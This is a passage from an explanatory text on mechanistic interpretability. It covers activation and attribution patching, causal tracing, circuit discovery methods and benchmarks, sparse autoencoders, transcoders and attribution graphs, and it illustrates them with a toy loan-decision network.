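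A patch can also combine activations that never occur together. Suppose two activations always stay within a circle of radius 1. The pairs (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are both possible, but copying the 0.9 from the first pair into the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside the circle, about 1.27 from the centre. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proved that enough swaps of this kind will produce values outside the natural range, unless that range is a box with sides parallel to the activation axes. The loan network is simple enough to handle any pair of values sensibly. A large network may behave strangely on combinations that never occurred in training, and an analyst could mistake that behaviour for evidence about the component.

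### Estimating many patches at once

Exact patching needs a separate run for each component. This is easy for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small but slow for larger models, which can have tens of thousands of neurons in each layer. *Attribution patching* estimates the effects of all the components from one gradient calculation.

If *h* is the current activation, δ is the change a patch would make and M is the output measure, the true effect is

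Δ = M(h + δ) − M(h)

For a small change, a straight line with the slope of M at *h* gives a good approximation:

M(h + δ) ≈ M(h) + ∇M(h) · δ

Subtracting M(h) leaves the estimate, which is the gradient times the change in activation:

Δ̂ = ∇M(h) · δ

For X, *h* is (1, 1), and removing both activations means δ = (−1, −1). Because *r* is flat at X, its gradient is (0, 0) and the estimate is 0, but the true change is −1. The method misses the effect for the same reason that plain gradients gave all of X's inputs a score of zero.

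Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analysed this error by adding the next term of the approximation:

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H contains the second derivatives, which describe how the slope changes. They found that most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the patch, not from the patched component. Their correction estimates the second-order term with one additional backward pass through the network. A version that requires more computation divides the patch into several steps and recalculates the slope and the correction at each.

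The one-step correction wouldn't help with X, because *r* consists of straight pieces and H is zero. With five steps, *a* + *b* is 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 at the start of each step. The slope is 0 for the first three and 1 for the last two, and each step lowers the sum by 0.4, so the estimate becomes −0.8.

Zhang and Wang tested the methods on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, they expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects.

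| Model and task | Attribution patching | With five-step correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 56.9% |

The correction removes most of the error when the models have to name a person, but hardly any when they have to recall a fact. Such errors can hide an important component. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the estimate, so an analyst who checked only the top 20 estimates would have missed it. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues had already warned in *AtP* (2024) that the method overlooks important components. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimates matched exact patching only weakly (an R² of 0.27) and tended to be about twice the real effects.

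A few exact measurements can improve the rest of the estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patched 256 neurons per layer exactly, including some chosen as a representative sample. They then shifted all the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. This lowered the error by 17–26% in Gemma-2-9B and 14–18% in Qwen3-32B, compared with using the same computing time to check only the largest estimates. The remaining errors added up to roughly 1% of the total effects. That figure covers all the neurons in a layer, so it isn't comparable with the table above, which covers only the five most important components.

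A related correction for average effects over many prompts was less reliable. It reduced the error by 75–79% on factual questions but increased it by 52% on the name task in one model, Qwen2.5-7B.

Zhang and colleagues also note that accurate estimates for individual components do not confirm a claim about a group of them. X's refusal is an example, because patching one component at a time misses their joint effect, even when each result is exact.

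### When other parts make up for a missing one

Both of X's reasons are active before anyone changes the network. In a transformer, removing one part may also change what later parts do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a language model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They removed one layer's output at a time by replacing it with the same layer's outputs from 15 other prompts.

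One study compared two measures of a layer's importance. The *direct effect* is how much removing the layer changes the top answer's logit when every other part keeps its original activation. The *total effect* is the change when later layers can respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller, although one might expect it to be larger because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that rely on it.

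In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less after the removal. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Removing a middle layer that directly adds 10 to the logit would therefore lower the logit by only about 3. McGrath and colleagues found these responses in a model trained without *dropout*, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout might produce backup heads.

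Removing a part of the network doesn't by itself show whether a later part has switched on or has just stopped counteracting the removed part. Suppose part A adds 10 to a logit. A *backup* might add 0 while A is working and 7 once A is removed. A *counterweight* might always add −0.7 times A's contribution, which is −7 normally and 0 once A is removed. In both cases, removing A raises the later part's contribution by 7 and lowers the logit by 3. Halving A's contribution distinguishes them, because the counterweight's contribution would change to −3.5, while a backup that activates only when A is fully removed would still add 0.

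Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ran a test of this kind on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as they judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the effect on the answer. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their normal values towards their values for the opposite answer, and measured the response in 81 later parts of the models. Of these, 68 responded roughly linearly, with 52 counteracting the original signal and 16 reinforcing it.

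This is good evidence for counterweights on that task, but the team chose parts whose weights were linked to words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, they found that seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task were counterweights. If these include the backup heads, Mueller's description of those heads as inactive until the main ones fail would need revising.

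Layers can also counteract each other in an intact model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, examined seven families of language models and found that in five of them, layers tended to reverse part of what the previous layer added. On a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction), the contributions of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2. A large direct effect may therefore be short-lived. The pattern was absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain that model's backup heads.

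*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) classifies the hydra effect as overdetermination. The label fits X better than it fits the hydra effect, because either of X's reasons is sufficient on its own, while the compensation in McGrath and colleagues' model was only partial. In both cases, the practical advice is to test parts together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the main circuit first and then looks for parts that have become important. In X's run, this would show that *b* matters once *a* is gone. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) instead searches for a small set of components to change together.

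### Finding a fact and editing it

*Causal tracing* is a form of denoising that researchers use to find where a language model holds a fact. They add random noise to the tokens that name the subject, so that the model loses the answer. They then restore the original activations in one place and see how much of the answer's probability returns:

tracing effect = p(answer | noisy subject, restored activation) − p(answer | noisy subject)

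*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "The Space Needle is in the city of". The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 normally and 0.001 with the noise. Earlier researchers had found the largest average effects in early and middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject's name. They used this result to decide where to edit a model, which means changing its weights so that it gives a different answer.

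Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing shows which layers to edit. If it does, edits should work best in layers with large tracing effects. They took 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J reproduced correctly and used an editing method called ROME to replace each with a falsehood, at several different layers. At layer 6, the layer usually edited, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

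Those figures may exaggerate the point, because ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But the result also held for three other editing methods and for tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where the choice of layer explained much less of the variation. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2%.

This may be because an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions, so their result does not show that tracing is wrong. They caution that the result may not hold for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

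The loan network shows why the questions differ. Applicant Z has no debt gap, and the lender refuses Z only because of a postcode score of 1. The postcode weight stores the rule, and the activation *b* = 1 carries the information in Z's run. But the lender could also reverse the refusal by subtracting 0.5 from *a* + *b* before the output step, an edit that has nothing to do with postcodes in particular. When Z asks for an explanation, the relevant question is what the network used, and the easiest place for an engineer to fix the result is poor evidence of that.

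Tracing can also point to different locations depending on the method. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak around layer 16 when they used random noise, but not when they replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. The peak was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways that ordinary text doesn't, and recommend replacing the subject instead.

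Even the wording of a prompt can change which layer tracing identifies. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on which of three phrasings it used. But *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same two broad regions in all four models it examined, one in early to middle MLP layers at the end of the subject's name and the other in later attention layers where the answer appears. Tracing seems more reliable for broad regions than for a single layer, so it may be less useful for explaining one particular decision.

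### Patching in larger models

Patching can give clearer results in larger models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) looked for signs of planned rhymes in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers paired lines that ended in different words, such as "bliss" and "joy", and copied the last word's activations from one run into the other. The effect was barely distinguishable from zero in the two smallest models, but it peaked at 0.48 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.74 in the largest. The test used only five pairs of lines with 20 samples each, so the largest model's result has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 0.55 to 0.93. Copying the activations at the line break had no clear effect in any model.

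A weak effect in a large model is harder to interpret. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) disrupted the answer that Gemma 3 27B was assessing, then restored the model's activations at one position and layer at a time. Restoring one position brought back only part of the model's original confidence, while restoring another brought back nearly all of it. According to the paper, the partial recovery is expected because the disruption still reached the output through other positions and layers. An analyst who finds a small effect from restoring one part therefore has to restore several together before concluding that the part hardly mattered.

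## Finding the circuit behind a behaviour

Patching shows which components matter, but not how they work together. To find that out, researchers treat the network as a graph of points (*nodes*) joined by arrows (*edges*). They then look for a circuit, a small part of the graph that can produce the behaviour by itself.

### The network as a graph

The loan network has six nodes: the inputs *d*, *i* and *p*, the units *a* and *b*, and the output *r*. Its five edges are d→a, i→a, p→b, a→r and b→r.

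In a transformer, the nodes are usually the attention heads, the MLP layers, the initial encoding of the tokens and the output. Each component takes its input from the residual stream, which is the sum of the outputs of all earlier nodes, so it has an edge from every one of them. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. Researchers often count three edges from each earlier node to a head, because the head's query, key and value can each use that node's output separately. This gives 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP layers and 157 into the output, or 32,491 in total.

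To test a circuit, an analyst runs the network on one input but gives every edge outside the circuit the value it has for a comparison input. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, score the result as

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_comparison) / (m_full − m_comparison)

where *m* is the output measure. A circuit that matches the full network scores 1, and one that does no better than the comparison run scores 0.

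Suppose we keep only the postcode path, p→b→r, for applicant X and take everything else from Y. Then *a* is 0, *b* is 1 and *r* is 1, so the faithfulness is (1 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 1. The debt path also scores 1 by itself. X's refusal therefore has two perfectly faithful circuits that share no edges.

### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

Wang and colleagues found the best-known circuit in a language model by studying how GPT-2 small names the person who receives something. Their example sentence mentions Mary and John, then stops after "John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". They call the task *indirect object identification* because the missing name is the indirect object of the last verb. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name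 99.3% of the time, and the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher on average.

The researchers worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that directly affected it, then for heads that affected those, and so on. They used *path patching*, which replaces a head's activation only on its direct routes to chosen receivers. They took the replacement activation from a version of the sentence with three unrelated names, which has no single correct answer. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

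| Class of heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", detect that the name has occurred before and record where |
| Induction heads | Do the same by a different route, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") | Carry this information to the last token, where it steers the name movers away from "John" |
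| Name movers | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Take over the copying if someone disables the name movers |

Together, these heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Separate experiments supported each role. On average, the name movers gave 59% of their attention to the correct name. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. For all three name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

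The S-inhibition heads pass on both the name to avoid and its position in the sentence, and the position has the larger effect. Wang and colleagues compare the position information to a pointer in a computer program, which gives the location of information instead of a copy. They are less sure why the negative name movers exist, but suggest that these heads may make the model less confident and so reduce the penalty for its mistakes.

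If the rule is right, repeating "Mary" should make the model choose the wrong name more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause made the model give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered the figure to 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit, but the result is a useful check on their account.

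### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit's faithfulness by replacing the outputs of the heads outside it with their averages over the three-name sentences. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so they estimated that it achieved 87% of the model's performance.

X's case shows why this isn't enough, since the postcode path is fully faithful but leaves out the debt. A second test, *completeness*, removes the same set of parts K from the circuit C and from the model M, and compares the results:

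incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Here F is the average output measure. If C is the postcode path and K is *b*, the circuit's *r* falls to 0, while the full network still has the debt path and gives 1. The incompleteness is 1, the worst possible value for this network.

For GPT-2 small, this score was low when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Those sets usually mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain them. The circuit must therefore leave out something that the model can use when those heads are removed.

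The third test, *minimality*, checks that every part *v* belongs in the circuit. It looks for a set K such that removing *v* as well makes a difference:

minimality = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

In the circuit with both of X's paths, removing *b* alone changes nothing. But removing *b* after *a* lowers *r* from 1 to 0, so *b* passes. All the heads in the GPT-2 circuit also passed, though removing some of them changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

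A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the circuit with 26 heads, but it was much easier to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete. An analyst who looked only at faithfulness would have chosen the circuit that left more out, and could do the same with X's two reasons.

The study also left every MLP layer in place. The model failed at the task when the researchers removed all the MLP layers after the first, so the 26 heads are not the whole mechanism.

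### Searching edge by edge

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. The analyst supplies the graph, a set of prompts, a matching set of comparison prompts and a threshold τ. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with the full graph and visit the nodes in order from the output back to the inputs.
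2. At each node, provisionally cut one incoming edge by giving it its value from the comparison run.
3. Measure how much further this moves the output probabilities from the full model's. The measure is the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical.
4. Remove the edge permanently if the increase is below τ, then go on to the next edge.

In symbols, with G for the full model and H for what remains of the graph, an edge goes if

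D_KL(G ‖ H without the edge) − D_KL(G ‖ H) < τ

We can run this search on X with Y as the comparison, using the change in *r* instead of the KL divergence and a threshold of 0.1. If we test a→r first, cutting it leaves *r* at 1, so the search removes the edge. Cutting b→r would now lower *r* to 0, so the search keeps that edge and returns the postcode path. If we test b→r first, it returns the debt path. Conmy and colleagues also report a case where the order of testing affected their results. A lender that relied on this search could leave one of X's two reasons out of its explanation because of the order in which the software tested the edges.

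"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" is best known for its result on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, kept 68 of the model's approximately 32,000 edges (connections between components), and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

ACDC did less well in other tests. On the name task, it missed the negative name movers when the researchers measured logit difference, and it found them only at very low thresholds when they used KL divergence. The results also depended heavily on the replacement values. On two tiny transformers that ran a known algorithm, ACDC did poorly with values from comparison prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros.

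The search is also slow because it reruns the prompts for each edge it tests. GPT-2 small can require tens of thousands of runs, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components.

### Scoring all the edges at once

*Edge attribution patching* (EAP), which *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* introduced, applies the gradient shortcut from the previous section to edges. An edge from node *u* to node *v* gets the score

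(z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L

where z_u is the output of *u* for the original prompt, z′_u is its output for the comparison prompt, and ∇_v L is the gradient of the output measure with respect to the input of *v*. The analyst keeps the *k* edges with the largest scores, ignoring signs. The method needs only two forward passes through the model and one backward pass, however many edges there are.

On two of three tasks, EAP came closer than ACDC to the circuits people had found by hand. But those circuits are an imperfect standard, because the people who found them may have missed edges or included unnecessary ones. The paper recommends using EAP to discard most of the edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

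EAP would find no circuit for X, because *r* is flat there and every gradient is zero. Hanna and colleagues fixed this by borrowing from integrated gradients. Their version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over *m* blends of the original input x and the comparison input x′:

(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ_{k=1}^{m} ∇_v L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

With five blends of Y and X, *a* + *b* is 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is 1 for the first two and 0 for the others, so it averages 0.4. Both *a* and *b* change by 1 between the applicants, so a→r and b→r each score 0.4, ignoring signs, and the circuit can include both reasons. Exact patching of one edge at a time would have given both edges a score of 0, so in this case the approximation is more informative than the exact measurement.

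Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On subject–verb agreement, where the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, while EAP-IG's circuits avoided this problem. On the name task, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, but circuits based on exact patching exceeded 0.8.

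All three methods need pairs of prompts and a way to measure the output. They differ mainly in how they score the edges and how much computation that takes.

| Method | Score for an edge | Which edges stay | Cost | Main published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Increase in KL divergence from cutting the edge, after all earlier cuts | Those that score at least τ | Up to one run per edge | Kept 68 of about 32,000 edges for the "war" prompts, all in the hand-made circuit |
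| EAP | Change in activation times the gradient | The top *k* | Two forward passes, one backward pass | Closer than ACDC to hand-made circuits on two of three tasks |
| EAP-IG | Change in activation times an average gradient | A chosen number, through a step-by-step search from the output | Up to *m* times as much as EAP; Hanna and colleagues used *m* = 5 | At least as faithful as EAP on six tasks |

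*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, recommends EAP-IG as the default. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that EAP-IG's circuits need more edges than ACDC's. With the same number of edges, EAP-IG's circuits kept only 2–15% of the model's accuracy in four language models, compared with 79–99% for ACDC's. ACDC's search is slower, but it is probably fast enough for someone who has to explain a small model, such as a typical credit-scoring model.

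### A shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) lets researchers compare such methods on the same tests. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark and the results of a competition based on it. The benchmark covers the name task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Its four models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters.

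The organisers use hidden test data to calculate the faithfulness of each method's circuits at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges. One score, CPR, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, and higher is better. The other, CMD, is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1, so 0 is best. A circuit can have a faithfulness above 1 if it favours the correct answer more strongly than the full model does, which improves its CPR but worsens its CMD. Arad and colleagues suggest CMD for explaining everything a model does to reach its answer, including unwanted behaviour, so CMD is the more relevant score for a disclosure.

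In November 2025, the best CPR for the name task in GPT-2 small was 2.43, from an entry that averaged four methods' scores. EAP-IG scored 1.85 and EAP scored 1.20. Several methods had a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03, compared with 0.75 for a random circuit. On the harder science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, the best CMD was 0.18.

In September 2026, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reported taking first place on the official leaderboard with an average of 5.6. This is presumably a CPR score, since a circuit that matched its model at every size would score only 1.

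Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues found in *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) that most of the leader's advantage in CPR came from circuits that overshot the model. They compared the leader with their own method, JuntaLearner, by adding up 1 − CMD over 12 combinations of model and task from the public test data. JuntaLearner scored 9.1 out of a possible 12, and the leader scored 1.0. The leader did better on a third measure, which gives more weight to small circuits, so which method looks best can depend on the measure.

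JuntaLearner patches sets of heads together, moving from large sets to smaller ones, and gradually learns which sets matter. This should suit cases like X's, where no single change has any effect. It can also hold later heads at their original values, as in Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause. In GPT-2 small, removing the name movers as a group seemed to matter less than removing their backups (0.14 against 0.74), because the backups compensated. With later heads held fixed, the order reversed (1.16 against 0.60). However, training JuntaLearner with all later heads held fixed lowered its scores on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Llama-3.1-8B, training took at most 16 minutes for the slowest task, while exact patching of every head took 97.

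Vaidyanathan and colleagues also checked whether removing a circuit disabled only the task it was meant to explain. In the model Qwen3-1.7B, removing the circuits found by one version of EAP-IG disabled four of five tasks about as well as the best methods did. But for three of the five tasks, it did more damage on average to the other tasks. Those circuits probably included parts that the model needs for many purposes. If a bank found such a circuit in a language model that screens applications, it would be misleading to call it "the part that refuses loans".

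### The same task in different words

A circuit that works for one set of prompts may fail when the wording changes. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks. For the name task, for example, they used three people instead of two, or single letters instead of names. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant, keeping the top 5% of edges, and then tested each circuit on other variants of the same task.

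They tested 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant's prompts about as well as that variant's own circuit did. In 86 pairs this held in only one direction, and in 7 it held in neither. For the name task, only 3 of 21 pairs transferred both ways. One-way transfer may mean that one mechanism includes the other, or that two different mechanisms overlap.

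One task lists which object is in which box and then asks what a particular box contains. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object on the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. By contrast, all nine pairs from a task about continuing a repeated sequence transferred both ways.

High faithfulness also doesn't show that a circuit represents a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues looked for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using an equal mix of arithmetic and box prompts.

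| Circuit from | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic prompts | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Box prompts | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| The mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did well on both tasks because it combined parts of two circuits. Of its edges, 15% appeared only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 28% in both.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which edges matter for each one before searching for circuits. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, this mostly separated the two variants without using their labels. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. Grouping is therefore a reasonable way to look for a hidden mixture of mechanisms, but finding no clear groups doesn't show that there is only one.

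### What a circuit would tell a refused applicant

The same problem can arise in the loan network. Suppose the lender searches for a single circuit using all the applicants it refused, some because of their debt and others because of their postcode. The circuit would contain both paths, and its output would match the network's for each of these applicants. But the lender refused Z, who has no debt gap, only because of the postcode. Z could read an accurate description of the circuit and still think that debt contributed to the refusal.

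A circuit of this kind describes how a network handles a set of cases, so it is more useful to a supervisor than to Z. If the circuit contains a path from the postcode to the output, and cutting that path changes some decisions, the supervisor knows that the postcode can affect decisions. Finding out whether it affected Z's decision still requires a separate test on Z's application.

Some researchers instead look for the circuit a model uses on a single prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that extracts a circuit from one forward pass, without patching. On the name task, the circuits for individual prompts clustered by sentence structure, and circuits in different clusters identified the right name in different ways. Explaining one decision requires this level of detail, but a circuit that traces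 how heads direct their attention may still leave out what the MLP layers do.

Most of the tasks in these studies have short prompts and one clearly correct answer, and MIB includes only combinations of model and task where accuracy is at least 75%. The task closest to a decision about a person is a gender bias test that Hanna and colleagues ran on GPT-2 small. Given "The nurse said that", the model tends to continue with "she". For comparison, they replaced stereotypically female professions with "man" and stereotypically male ones with "woman". Both EAP and EAP-IG found circuits with a faithfulness above 0.8, so the approach can locate the parts behind an unwanted association, although choosing a pronoun is a much simpler task than choosing whom to hire.

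An employer that screens applications with a language model could adapt this test by using pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's apparent gender and measuring the difference between the logits for "invite" and "reject". The circuit would show how the model responds to gender in those CVs, but would omit parts that assess experience or qualifications the same way for both CVs in a pair, even if those parts decided most applications.

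The employer would also have to explain the result in plain terms. For example, head 9.6 in GPT-2 small is one of the name movers, but no one could tell what it copies from its number alone, and Wang and colleagues had to work that out.

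## Identifying the concepts a network uses

An analyst who finds that a component mattered to a decision still has to work out what the component represents. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two approaches. In reverse engineering, analysts split a network into parts and then try to describe what each part does. In concept-based methods, they start with a concept, such as race or income, and look for the parts that represent it. Starting with a concept takes less work, but it can miss concepts nobody thought to look for. For example, some image classifiers have identified fish partly by the fingers of the people holding them, and few analysts would have thought to test for fingers.

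### Why one neuron can stand for several things

In the loan network, *b* depends only on the postcode and is high when the postcode is bad. Neurons in large networks are often *polysemantic*: they respond to several unrelated things. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) attributes this to the limited number of neurons a network has. In this arrangement, usually called *superposition*, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them.

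Suppose the lender adds a third concept, a short job history, but the network has only two activations in which to store all three. Unlike *a* and *b*, these two can be negative. The network could give each concept its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

debt: (1, 0)

postcode: (−0.5, 0.87)

job history: (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in the concept's direction, adds the results and applies ReLU. An applicant whose only problem is debt produces activations of (1, 0). The check correctly gives 1 for debt and ReLU(−0.5) = 0 for the other two concepts. An applicant with both debt and a bad postcode produces (0.5, 0.87), the sum of the two directions. The check gives 0.5 for each of these concepts instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well only if few applicants have more than one problem.

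Neither activation has a single meaning here. The first, for example, rises with debt and falls with a bad postcode or a short job history.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network meant to undo superposition. It converts activations into many features, only a few of which should be active at once, and then rebuilds the original activations from them. In the example, a simple SAE would have three features, one for each direction. For (1, 0), the debt feature is 1 and the SAE rebuilds the activations exactly. For (0.5, 0.87), the debt and postcode features are 0.5 each, and adding half of each direction gives only (0.25, 0.43), which is half the original activations. The difference between the original and rebuilt activations is called *reconstruction error*.

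A *transcoder* imitates an MLP layer by predicting the layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs activations (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). An analyst can put a transcoder in the layer's place and trace the direct effect of one feature on another. Transcoders don't seem to be less accurate than SAEs. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared the two in six places in an image-generating model, and transcoders did as well as SAEs or slightly better with the same number of active features.

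Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study by the AI company Anthropic, used a *cross-layer* transcoder. Each of its features takes input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ holds the activations of that layer's features, ŷ^ℓ is the predicted MLP output, and y^ℓ is the true output. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ and y, plus a penalty that grows as features become more active. A heavier penalty gives fewer active features but a larger error.

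The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, about 235 of which were active per token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%.

People then label the features, mostly by reading texts in which each is active. The features can be narrower than the concept an analyst has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Larger transcoders produced even narrower features. If a network stored "bad postcode" this way, an analyst might find a dozen features for different kinds of postcode and have to group them by hand.

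### How to build an attribution graph

An *attribution graph* shows how features combined to produce one output for one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it roughly as follows:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. Replace the MLP layers with the transcoder.
3. At each layer, add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction.
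4. Hold the attention patterns, and the numbers used to rescale activations between layers, at their recorded values.
5. Calculate the effect of each active feature on later features and on the output.
6. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence, and group similar features.

Because of steps 3 and 4, the result gives exactly the same output as the original model for this prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for this prompt, because the error terms differ between inputs.

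Step 4 also makes the effects simple to calculate. The edge from feature *s* to feature *t* is

A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t}

where a_s is the activation of *s* and w_{s→t} is the combined weight of all the direct routes between them. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. If a "refuse" feature received 0.7 from debt and 0.3 from an error term, for example, the analyst could account for 70% of its input.

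The error terms are also nodes in the graph. They influence the output, but they have no incoming edges, so researchers can't trace them back to the prompt. In one test, Claude refused a malware request disguised with scrambled capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't find out what had led to the refusal.

The graph also doesn't explain how the attention patterns formed, because the method holds them fixed. When Claude answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature that marks the correct option. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step took place in the attention patterns. Similarly, if an employer's model picked out one line of a CV, the graph could show that the line affected the decision but not why the model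 attended to it.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour, but hundreds of nodes can remain.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have worked out the state first or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, and the graph contained both routes. In the first, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin".

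The researchers tested this in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for naming a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". These results are good evidence that the answer depended on an intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the output.

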